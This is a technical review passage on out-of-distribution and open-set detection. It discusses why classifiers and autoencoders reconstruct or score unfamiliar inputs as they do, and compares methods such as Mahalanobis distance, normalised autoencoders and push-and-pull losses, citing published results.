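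Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC on unknown ones, across several datasets and training methods. To explain this, they propose that training lengthens the feature vectors of known classes, while images with uncertain predictions keep shorter ones. Better classifiers produce a larger difference in length, and unknown images tend to have uncertain predictions. The maximum logit reflects this difference, which softmax largely cancels out.

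However, accuracy does not fully explain how well a classifier detects unknown classes. On TinyImageNet, label smoothing raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6, whereas an earlier set of changes had raised accuracy by 4.8 points and AUROC by 3.4. For ImageNet classifiers of many designs, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Vaze and colleagues ask in their title whether a good classifier is all you need, and conclude only that they lack the evidence to say no.

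They also argued that a detector may pass the standard tests just by responding to differences in colour or texture between datasets. They replaced these tests with the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes bird species, car models and aircraft variants. In its hardest aircraft test, each unknown class belongs to the same family as a known one. For example, the Airbus A330-300 and A330-200 are in the same family. The maximum logit reached 82% on the hard aircraft classes and 79% on the hard birds. Pixel error would probably do much worse, because a decoder that can reconstruct one variant of an aircraft can reconstruct most of another.

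The similarity of unknown classes to known ones affected AUROC far more than the number of unknown classes did. On ImageNet, choosing unknown classes that resembled the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points.

### Open-set recognition in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly supports the link between accuracy and open-set performance. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the link appears to hold for classifiers that match images to text descriptions, but found no clear link for models that locate objects in an image. The most accurate of those models was the worst at rejecting unknown objects. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, reports that scores sensitive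 to the length of the feature vector did consistently well at scale. Outlier exposure, the best method on the standard benchmarks, did poorly at scale.

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia et al., 2026) describes reconstruction as one of the earlier approaches. Recent methods instead train the encoder to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. On the hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, their best AUROCs were about 73% for birds, 78% for aircraft and 82% for cars. An ordinary classifier using the softmax score reached 68%, 75% and 80% in the same setup.

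For birds and aircraft, these figures are lower than those of the plain classifier from 2021, evidently because differences in training can still outweigh differences in method. Vaze and colleagues started from differently pretrained networks and trained for three times as long. Their bird classifier was 86% accurate, compared with 77% for the best one in the 2026 paper.

*Open Horizons* (2025) makes the same point with frozen encoders, applying four scores to each of three pretrained networks. Switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 60% to 84%. The best of the other scores improved on that by less than four points. CLIP has an advantage because its training images probably included many of the supposedly unknown classes. Even so, a threshold that caught 95% of unknown images also flagged at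 least 38% of the known ones.

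## Why deep networks return something close to an average

If MLOSR's decoder rebuilds unknown classes badly even though its loss does not reward this, the cause must lie in how deep networks respond to inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, when inputs are high-dimensional, a network's output tends to move closer to one fixed value as the input becomes less familiar. A common view is instead that networks respond to unfamiliar inputs erratically, and often with high confidence.

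### Drift towards a constant

That value is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss when the network ignores its input:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the training targets and $\ell$ is the loss. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of images from ten classes, the solution gives each class a probability of 10%. As the output drifts towards this solution, the top probability falls, which would help explain why the maximum softmax probability works as a detector. For squared error, the solution is the average target.

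In one experiment, Kang and colleagues used squared error to train a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a CIFAR-10 image: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Each class is correct for a tenth of the images, so the average reward for naming it is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. As they added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. A program that picked the answer with the highest predicted reward therefore abstained more often.

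The full study used eight training datasets, seven of images and one of text. It used convolutional networks for the images and a transformer for the text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches, and skin images from other countries. The three losses were the logarithmic classification loss, squared error, and a Gaussian loss for which the network predicts both a value and its uncertainty.

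To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. Their OOD score was the average probability that this classifier gave to the right answer on the test set. It ranged from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly separable ones. As the score rose, outputs moved closer to the optimal constant, fairly consistently across datasets and losses. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted uncertainty grew, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

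The evidence for transformers is weaker than the rest. It comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could have produced part of the drift.

### How the features shrink

A network layer computes $\sigma(W\phi + b)$, where $\phi$ holds the features from the layer below, $W$ the weights, $b$ the biases and $\sigma$ a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The weights respond strongly to some directions in $\phi$ and hardly at all to others. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two features. It then passes on a signal of 5 for a familiar input with features $(5, 1)$ and a signal of 1 for an unfamiliar input with features $(1, 5)$, although both feature vectors have the same length.

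If this happens at every layer, the losses multiply. Five layers that each pass on 70% of the usual signal leave 17% of it. The biases are the same for every input, so they make up a growing share of the activity in later layers and eventually determine the output.

Kang and colleagues checked each step in a four-layer network for digits and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of the features lay along the directions to which the weights responded most strongly. The signal $W\phi$ in the later layers also shrank, more so with each layer. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output computed from the remaining biases alone closely matched the optimal constant. They found similar shrinkage in a larger ImageNet network, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers.

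Kang and colleagues' theory covers only ReLU networks that separate two classes. Training pushes such networks towards weight matrices that respond to few directions, and to almost only one in very deep and wide networks. They prove that if the features of unfamiliar inputs miss that direction at any layer, the final output is small. They don't prove that the features do miss it, but their measurements support that hypothesis. The theory also only partly explains the biases. It shows that a bias in the last layer depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so the bias matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

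The paper describes two exceptions. Adversarial digits were more unfamiliar than ordinary test digits by the OOD score, yet their features were larger at every layer and the outputs were further from the constant. This is probably because the perturbations, which are chosen to change the output, line up the features with the weights. The other exception involves a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur moved its outputs towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels over the image, moved them away and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated rough texture as wrinkles. In both cases, the unfamiliar input contains a strong version of something the network responds to. Many unfamiliar images probably do too, since letters, for example, have bold strokes, as digits do.

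### The average image as a reconstruction

For a decoder trained on squared error, the targets are the training images themselves. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to a constant output $c$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - c\rVert^2 = -\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - c) = 0$$

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i = \bar{x}$$

The best constant reconstruction is the average training image. If decoders follow the same pattern, they should reconstruct a very unfamiliar input as a blurred average, with an error of about $\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2$. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test decoders.

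Subtracting the average image $\bar{x}$ from the input gives that error without a network. The network would still be essential for detection, because it lowers the errors of familiar images. Suppose it reduces their average error to 10% of their average squared distance from $\bar{x}$. An unfamiliar image at a typical distance from $\bar{x}$ would then have ten times the average familiar error, which is easily enough to notice.

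Partial drift would be much harder to detect. If the reconstruction lies a fraction $s$ of the way from a perfect copy to the average, then

$$\hat{x} = (1-s)\,x + s\,\bar{x},\qquad \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = s^2\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2$$

When a reconstruction has drifted halfway from the input to the average, its squared error is only a quarter of what it would be at the average. When it has drifted a fifth of the way, the error is 4%. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, drift grows with unfamiliarity, so a new class from the same dataset may cause too little drift to detect.

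A decoder would also be expected to drift less than a classifier, because reconstructing an input takes more features than labeling it. The decoder's weights must therefore respond to more directions, which makes them more likely to respond to an unfamiliar input. The linear network with $k = 2$ shows both outcomes, since it maps $(0, 0, 3)$ to the average, which is zero, but copies $(40, 0, 0)$ exactly.

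In joint training, the classification head and the decoder use the same code, so if the code shrinks, confidence falls and reconstruction error rises together. The two scores would then flag many of the same inputs, and adding a decoder would improve on the softmax baseline less than expected from the decoder's AUROC alone.

### Inputs close to the average

If the decoder returns the average image $\bar{x}$, an unfamiliar input close to $\bar{x}$ will get a low error. Fading an image towards $\bar{x}$ until only a fraction $c$ of the difference remains multiplies the error by $c^2$. Low-contrast images should therefore tend to go undetected, provided that they fade towards something like the average image.

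*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) describes a related weakness of autoencoders. When the training data forms separate clusters, the network is likely to reconstruct outliers that lie between them. The average of several classes often lies in such a gap, like the centre of the circle in the earlier example.

The low-contrast digits in the capsule experiments partly fit the prediction. The detector with an unconditioned decoder missed 49.4% of them, but it missed almost none of the foggy digits, which are much brighter than an average digit. However, a decoder that returned a faint copy of each faint digit would produce the same result. A ReLU network without biases does this, because multiplying its input by $c$ multiplies its output by $c$ and its squared error by $c^2$. Measuring how far the reconstructions were from the average digit would distinguish the two explanations.

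The average digit is also brighter than a blank image. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, give the average MNIST pixel value as 0.13, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The squares of 784 pixel values with that average add up to at least $784 \times 0.13^2$, or about 13. If the decoder returned exactly the average digit, a blank image would have an error of at least 13, and a detector with a lower threshold would flag it. The capsule network missed no low-contrast digits, so even if faint digits make some decoders return something close to an average, they evidently don't do so in every design.

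### A test with random pixels

Agarwala and colleagues also ran the closest available test of the average-image prediction. They trained nineteen autoencoders on MNIST, identical except for the size of the code, which ranged from 2 to 20 numbers, and repeated the training with a second random seed. They then fed each network ten sets of images made of random pixels, some mostly dark and others mostly bright.

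With longer codes, each network returned nearly the same picture for all ten sets, a "generalized character" that looked like handwriting but not like any digit. With short codes, the networks returned various images that looked like ordinary digits.

The results for longer codes support the idea that the output drifts towards a constant, but not that the constant is the average image. The average of the training digits doesn't depend on the seed or the code length, but the character changed with both. Agarwala and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not compare them with the average, so the pictures may resemble it more closely than they describe. Random pixels may also be a poor test of whether features shrink. An image of uniform random pixels has about three times the squared length of a typical digit, so its features could be large even if they overlap little with the weights.

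Most unfamiliar inputs differ greatly from any fixed image, so their reconstruction error is large whichever constant image the network returns. The inputs that go undetected are the ones that resemble that image. If the image changes with the random seed, so do the undetected inputs, and a second network trained from another seed might catch some of those the first one misses. Nobody appears to have tested this.

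Even when the reconstruction looked like a digit, the code often differed from the codes of real digits. Agarwala and colleagues inferred this from how the network responds to small changes around each code. A score based on the code could therefore catch some inputs whose reconstructions look ordinary.

### Stored training images

A network that is very large for its training set can return a particular training image instead of an average. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small ImageNet photographs until its error was almost zero. They then fed it 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of noise, repeatedly using each output as the next input. The only end points they found were training photographs.

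The training photographs act as attractors, points towards which nearby inputs move with each pass through the network. Deeper networks stored more training examples as attractors. Of 100 training digits, networks with 512 units per layer stored none at a depth of 1, 24 at a depth of 11 and 99 at a depth of 31. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a network can store a single training example this way, given particular starting weights. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the theory to several examples in extremely wide networks, under certain conditions.

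A detector normally runs the network only once, which may not reveal any of this. Suppose each pass moves an input 10% closer to a stored image. After one pass, the squared error is 1% of the squared distance to that image, so the output looks like a faithful copy. After 50 passes, only 0.5% of the original distance remains. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that, in a network trained on 2,000 digits, one pass could return something close to an unseen digit, although repeated passes ended at a training example.

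Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, propose using the path the code takes over repeated passes as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. They also found that storage doesn't require an oversized network. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. With codes of up to 16 numbers, the end points closely resembled training images, and the networks reconstructed test images less well. Both effects weakened with longer codes. In a digit autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers, all inputs led to the same end point early in training, and the number of end points grew as training continued. Training time may therefore affect how close a network is to returning a constant.

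### Copies or constants

In a reconstruction task, unlike in any of Kang and colleagues' tasks, the target is the input itself, so a network can solve the task by copying the input, a rule that also works for every unfamiliar input. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied when networks learn this rule, called the identity function, and when they learn a constant function. They trained networks on a single image of a 7, so the average training image and the stored example were the same. None of the networks had a short code, so all could have learned to copy.

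| Network | Trained on one digit | Trained on 60,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | Mostly noise | Rebuilds only digits |
| Fully connected, deep | Returns the training digit | Rebuilds only digits |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | Nearly copies any input | Nearly copies any input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | Returns the training digit | Nearly copies any input |

*What the networks return for unfamiliar images.*

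Depth mattered because convolutional layers with random starting weights blur an image until, after about eight layers, its shape is no longer visible. A shallow network could learn to recover the image during training. The 20-layer network trained on one digit instead learned to draw a 7 inwards from the edges of the image, whatever its input. Convolutional networks of intermediate depth did neither and behaved like edge detectors.

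Other design choices affected whether networks copied their input or returned a constant. Filters large enough to cover the whole image favoured the constant. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it unchanged, strongly favoured copying in fully connected networks.

The last column of the table matters most for detection. With 60,000 training digits, even the deepest convolutional networks learned to copy their input, so their reconstruction error would be almost useless for detecting unfamiliar images. The fully connected networks rebuilt new digits but failed on other patterns, which is what a detector needs. Depth alone therefore does not make a network return a constant. A short code should discourage copying, but how much depends on what unfamiliar images have in common with familiar ones.

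### When outputs grow instead of settling

Some networks' outputs keep growing outside the training range instead of settling. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. A ReLU network continues in a straight line from the edge of its training data. If its slope at $x = 3$ is 6, it predicts 27 at $x = 6$, where the correct answer is 36. A network with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, also grew without limit in both directions. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

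Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' results and attribute the difference to the setting. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers limit the size of features, and with high-dimensional inputs the biases tend to determine the output. Unlimited growth occurs in networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, typically with few input dimensions.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove part of this for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the output, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded for every input. A decoder with this property would reconstruct sufficiently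 extreme inputs with a large error, because its output stays bounded however large the input is.

Their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that all point in similar directions. They consider this very unlikely in high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, and suggest that this helps explain why Kang and colleagues saw outputs settle. Raw images may be an exception because pixel values are never negative, so any two digits with overlapping strokes point in similar directions unless preprocessing subtracts the average.

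Even so, outputs have little room to grow on images, since pixel values have a fixed range and many decoders limit their outputs to it. Sensor readings have no such limit, and for them linear extrapolation can be worse for detection than a wildly wrong output, because copying the input is a linear function. Rocha and colleagues point out that ReLU networks extrapolate correctly when the target function consists of straight pieces and the training data covers every bend. Bouman and Heskes argue that the same property can let a nonlinear decoder copy distant inputs like $(40, 0, 0)$.

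## Autoencoders that rebuild unfamiliar inputs well

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional autoencoder with a 16-number code on handwritten zeros alone. It rebuilt some images of other digits with less error than at least 48% of the test zeros, so a detector using that error could catch those images only by flagging at least 48% of the zeros too. The AUROC was 98%, so such images were uncommon, but people can easily tell them from zeros.

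Rebuilding unfamiliar inputs well is called outlier reconstruction, or "unexpected reconstruction" in *MSS-PAE* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Most of the evidence for it comes from autoencoders without a classification head. It has several causes, and fixing one may do little about the others.

### Far out along a kept direction

Denouden and colleagues suggest that the well-rebuilt digits lie close to the surface formed by the images the decoder can produce, but far from where the training images lie on that surface. The input $(40, 0, 0)$, which the linear network copied perfectly, is the simplest case of this.

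Bouman and Heskes looked for unfamiliar inputs that autoencoders rebuild well, using networks small enough to examine completely. They trained autoencoders with a one-number code on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and calculated the reconstruction error across the surrounding plane. With ReLU units, the network rebuilt a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the region occupied by the training points. The same happened with points scattered around a parabola, even in a much larger network. The network's output continues in a straight line there because no ReLU unit switches on or off past the edge of the data. A sigmoid network trained on the bell curve had no such region, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

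For images, they trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images, fed those images back into the network and measured the reconstruction errors. One code, far from those of the training digits, produced a shape that shared features with the three digits but did not resemble any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47.

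The gap between those two errors overstates the problem. The decoder generated the strange shape, so it can reproduce every detail of it, and the error is low whenever the encoder finds the right code. A real digit always has details that a two-number code cannot describe. An ordinary 4 generated by the decoder would probably also have an error far below 8.47. The example still matters because the network returns something that is not a digit almost unchanged, but a constructed example can't show how often real unfamiliar images come close to such shapes. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, one of the low-error regions outside the bulk of the data contained slanted 1s, which a detector should accept anyway.

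The failures depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Someone who has only familiar data therefore can't easily tell whether a particular network will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for unfamiliar inputs with low error before relying on a detector. A grid search is enough for a two-number code, and they suggest a gradient-based search for longer codes.

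Denouden and colleagues' repair is to measure how far the input's code is from the codes of the training data. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers in the code:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the code of the input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes. Multiplying every code by the same invertible matrix leaves this distance unchanged. The final score is the sum of the distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on validation data so that neither dominates.

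In the linear network with $k = 2$, familiar inputs get an average score of about 2.6. The input $(40, 0, 0)$ has no reconstruction error but scores 31 because of its distance. The input $(0, 0, 3)$ has an ordinary code but scores 159 because of its error.

Denouden and colleagues trained a separate network for each digit and each of ten code lengths, treating the other nine digits as OOD. The table gives the AUROC for zeros and twos.

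| Numbers in the code | Zeros, error | Zeros, error and distance | Twos, error | Twos, error and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
| 16 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 82.7 | 93.8 |
| 64 | 94.4 | 99.4 | 69.6 | 93.7 |
| 128 | 85.4 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 87.1 |
| 798 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 65.2 | 59.9 |

*AUROC in percent.*

The distance helped most with codes of 16 to 128 numbers. Even with code lengths chosen to work best for the error alone, adding the distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The average over all ten rose only from 91.7% to 92.8%, partly because the score for 5s, which used a two-number code, fell from 92% to 80%.

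The extra computation is small, but the distance relies on familiar codes forming a single cluster. This is reasonable for one digit, but with several classes the average code may lie in a gap between them, where an unfamiliar input would look typical. Bouman and Heskes found low-error inputs on the border between the codes of 0s and 1s, and warn that distances in the code do not always work.

### A code with room to spare

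For twos, the AUROC of the reconstruction error fell from 90% to 65% when the code grew from four numbers to 798. A longer code lets the network rebuild more details of familiar images, but many of those details also occur in unfamiliar ones. If the code is at least as long as the input, only the training process stops the network from copying everything, as the deep convolutional networks in *Identity Crisis* learned to do.

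The encoder's last convolutional layer has two channels, so if each pooling step halves the image's width and height, only 98 values reach the code. Even the longest codes in this experiment, with 798 numbers, would then hold no more information than those 98 values. This may explain why the error still worked moderately well. It may also explain why the distance did not, because the covariance matrix of such a code is hard to invert reliably.

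Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, give a clearer example of copying. They trained an autoencoder on high-quality photographs and tested whether its reconstruction error could detect noise, blur, rain and underwater haze. The typical pixel error was about 0.07% of the pixel range for both clean photographs and the most strongly blurred ones. Over 16 tests, the reconstruction error's AUROC averaged 50%.

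Shortening the code can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) points out that the shape of some datasets guarantees this. In the earlier example of a circle of radius 1, the ideal network used the angle as its one-number code. An ordinary network can't do this, because it is continuous and the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. Any continuous one-number code is the same for some pair of opposite points on the circle, so the decoder returns the same output for both. Because these points are 2 apart, at least one must have a squared error of 1 or more, which is at least as large as the error the ideal network gave to the centre of the circle. A two-number code avoids this, but it can also let the network copy the centre.

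A short code does not guarantee detection either. Physicists on the CMS experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN look for signs of new physics in jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes a plain autoencoder trained on simulated jets from top quarks, each summarised by eight numbers. The OOD inputs were simulated jets that contained dark matter. With a code of six numbers, the AUROC was close to 50%, and shorter codes, down to two numbers, did no better.

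Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, avoid the choice of a single code length. A detector can add noise to an input, use the model to remove it, and compare the result with the original. The noise hides fine details, and stronger noise hides coarser ones too, so the model has to restore them from what it learned about familiar images. The amount of noise therefore limits how much information about the input is available for rebuilding it, as the code length does in an autoencoder, but one diffusion model can use many different amounts.

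The worked example from the linear network shows why several noise levels help. For independent Gaussian inputs with variances $v_i$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best denoiser multiplies each noisy value by $v_i/(v_i+\sigma^2)$. The squared error of an input $x$, averaged over the noise, is then

$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{v_i+\sigma^2}\right)^2x_i^2+\left(\frac{v_i}{v_i+\sigma^2}\right)^2\sigma^2\right]$$

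| Noise variance | Average familiar error | Error of (0, 0, 3) | Error of (40, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 10 | 401 |

With weak noise, the error on $(0, 0, 3)$ is 24 times the average error on familiar inputs and stands out clearly, while the error on $(40, 0, 0)$ is only 2.5 times the average. With strong noise, the ratios are 3.5 and 141 respectively, so using both noise levels makes it possible to detect both inputs.

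This calculation assumes that the denoiser is perfect for familiar data and applies the same rule everywhere. A trained model may also have learned to restore edges and textures that occur in any photograph. The method is slow because diffusion models usually remove noise in many steps. With 50 steps at each of ten noise levels, one image requires 500 passes through the network, whereas an autoencoder needs one.

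### Parts that unfamiliar images share

A network can rebuild an unfamiliar image without having learned to copy every input if it can assemble the image from familiar parts. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* tests this by training an autoencoder on nine digits and treating the tenth as OOD. The AUROC averaged only 68% over the ten digits, with 84% for held-out 2s, 54% for 7s and 9s, and 13% for 1s. A 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, and a single stroke of many digits looks like a 1.

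Trained on all ten digits, the same kind of network detected half digits with an AUROC of 52% and composites of different digits with an AUROC of 76%. It failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

One fix, a memory module that Dong Gong and colleagues proposed in 2019, restricts the decoder to combinations of stored codes from the training data. Bouman and Heskes note that this limits how well the network rebuilds outliers but also makes it much worse at rebuilding familiar images.

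The normalised autoencoder, which *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* introduces, penalises the network for rebuilding images unlike the training data. It converts the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\big(-\ell(x)/T\big)$$

The constant $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows, and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to 1. If the network lowers its error on many unfamiliar images, $\Omega$ grows and familiar images become less probable. Training maximises the probability of the familiar images by following the gradient

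$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla\ell(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\nabla\ell(x)\big]\Big)$$

downhill. The first average lowers the error on training images. The second raises the error on samples from the network's own distribution, which are the images that it currently rebuilds well. Once the two distributions match, the terms cancel out.

The hardest step is finding these samples. The method starts from a random code and takes small, partly random steps towards codes whose decoded images have low errors. It then decodes the final code and continues the walk among the pixels. This second walk starts from an image the decoder can produce because the autoencoder is most likely to rebuild such images well. A short walk from training images might never reach a distant outlier with a low error.

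The average AUROC for held-out digits rose from 68% to 96%, and the AUROC for 1s rose from 13% to 92%. The AUROC for half digits and composites rose to over 99%.

This gain requires a fresh set of samples at every training step and careful tuning. With 9s held out, the AUROC was 96% when the method forced all codes onto a sphere, but only 66% when it did not. The experiments also used an extra OOD dataset, not just familiar data, to choose settings.

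The CMS Collaboration had trouble with it too. In its first attempt, the errors on training jets and on samples both grew without limit. A different loss prevented this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the network began to rebuild the dark-matter jets well. The loss did not show this change, and the average errors on training jets and samples stayed almost equal.

The Wasserstein distance did reveal it. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. The distance between the training jets and the network's samples rose sharply when detection got worse, so the collaboration used it as the training loss. The resulting network detected the dark-matter jets at least as well as any of the collaboration's normalised autoencoders, and training was more stable.

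Calculating the distance can make training up to ten times slower, but the trained detector is as fast as a plain autoencoder. High-dimensional inputs are a bigger obstacle. The sampling error of the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples of $d$ numbers, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples. This means 256 times as many when each sample has eight numbers, and $2^{784}$ times as many for a digit image with 784 pixels, which is infeasible. The collaboration suggests averaging distances along many one-dimensional projections, which avoids this growth.

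### Gaps between groups of familiar data

Bouman and Heskes also trained small autoencoders on two clusters of points and found, with both ReLU and sigmoid units, regions of low error between the clusters. The sigmoid units that handled each cluster overlapped in the middle, where their combined output happened to match the input. In the network trained on 0s and 1s, the decoder produced a mixture of the two digits that the network rebuilt with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on a training image was 1.61.

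Yamaç and colleagues explain such failures geometrically. They prove that if each group of familiar data lies along its own line through the origin, a linear network that rebuilds every group must also rebuild everything in the flat space the lines span. They call this "join blindness". The linear decoder that could combine two classes to copy $(3, 3)$ is an example. They argue that only a nonlinear network can rebuild the lines while rejecting the space between them. Ordinary training does not encourage a nonlinear network to do this.

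The opposite failure, "meet preference", occurs when the code is too short. The network then keeps what the groups have in common and loses what distinguishes them, so familiar inputs get large errors. A longer code can therefore sometimes help. Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7, treating the other seven digits as OOD. The AUROC was 86.6% with a two-number code and 89.3% with a nine-number code.

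Their repair is a loss term that they call "push and pull". It uses training images with a deliberate perturbation $e$, such as noise or blur:

$$d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\!\big(0,\ \alpha\, d(x+e,\,x) - d(\hat{x},\,x+e)\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the perturbed image $x+e$, and $d$ is a distance. The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the perturbed image until the distance between them is at least $\alpha$ times the size of the perturbation. Yamaç and colleagues add this term to the usual reconstruction loss on clean images.

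On the digits, push and pull alone raised the AUROC by only 0.4 points, to 89.7%. Also training a second autoencoder to rebuild the first one's codes, with the same loss, gave a larger gain. The first network rebuilt 1s well, although it had never trained on them. The second network changed their codes so that most of the decoded images resembled 7s, which gave the 1s a large error. For 8s, the first network already had a large error and the second added little. The full system, which also used hidden patches in the training images and a penalty that favours sparse codes, reached 92.9%.

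Push and pull improved detection of degraded photographs much more, raising the average AUROC from 50% to 93%. The network detected rain and underwater haze with AUROCs of 95% and 97%, although the training perturbations, which included blur and noise, included neither of these. Push and pull also raised the typical pixel error on clean photographs from about 0.07% to 0.7% of the pixel range. That error is still small, and detection only requires errors to be lower on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

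The method helps less with unfamiliar content. When Yamaç and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine as OOD, the average AUROC was 71.3%, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier method they list. They also used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of perturbation used in training, and a network learns little about ships from blurred images of cars.

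Push and pull may also weaken scores based on the code. In all 16 configurations that Yamaç and colleagues tested, the codes of unfamiliar inputs moved closer to familiar codes as the network learned to move unfamiliar inputs towards familiar ones. This makes the reconstruction differ more from the input, but it also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect by the distance between codes.

### Simple images are easy to rebuild

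An image with little detail can have a low reconstruction error even if the network rebuilds it badly for such a simple image. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* shows how much this matters for networks trained on natural photographs, using one set trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on ImageNet32 (ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels).

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, normalised | ImageNet32, plain | ImageNet32, normalised |
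|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.6 | 96.3 | 0.5 | 96.6 |
| Street numbers | 17.5 | 92.0 | 10.2 | 98.5 |
| Clothes | 65.0 | 81.9 | 91.5 | 99.4 |
| Faces | 65.5 | 88.7 | 32.5 | 94.9 |
| Random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*AUROC in percent for plain and normalised autoencoders.*

The plain autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 rebuilt a random street number better than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 82.5% of the time. Uniform grey images had lower errors than almost every familiar photograph. Random noise, which has more detail than any photograph, was easy to detect. Training on the larger and more varied ImageNet32 worsened the result for street numbers.

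Reversing the score would catch street numbers but miss noise. A two-sided rule like the one Shafaei and colleagues used could flag both noise and grey images, but it would help less with street numbers. If the errors for street numbers and familiar photographs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 17.5% means that a threshold low enough to flag only 5% of familiar photographs would catch only about 37% of street numbers.

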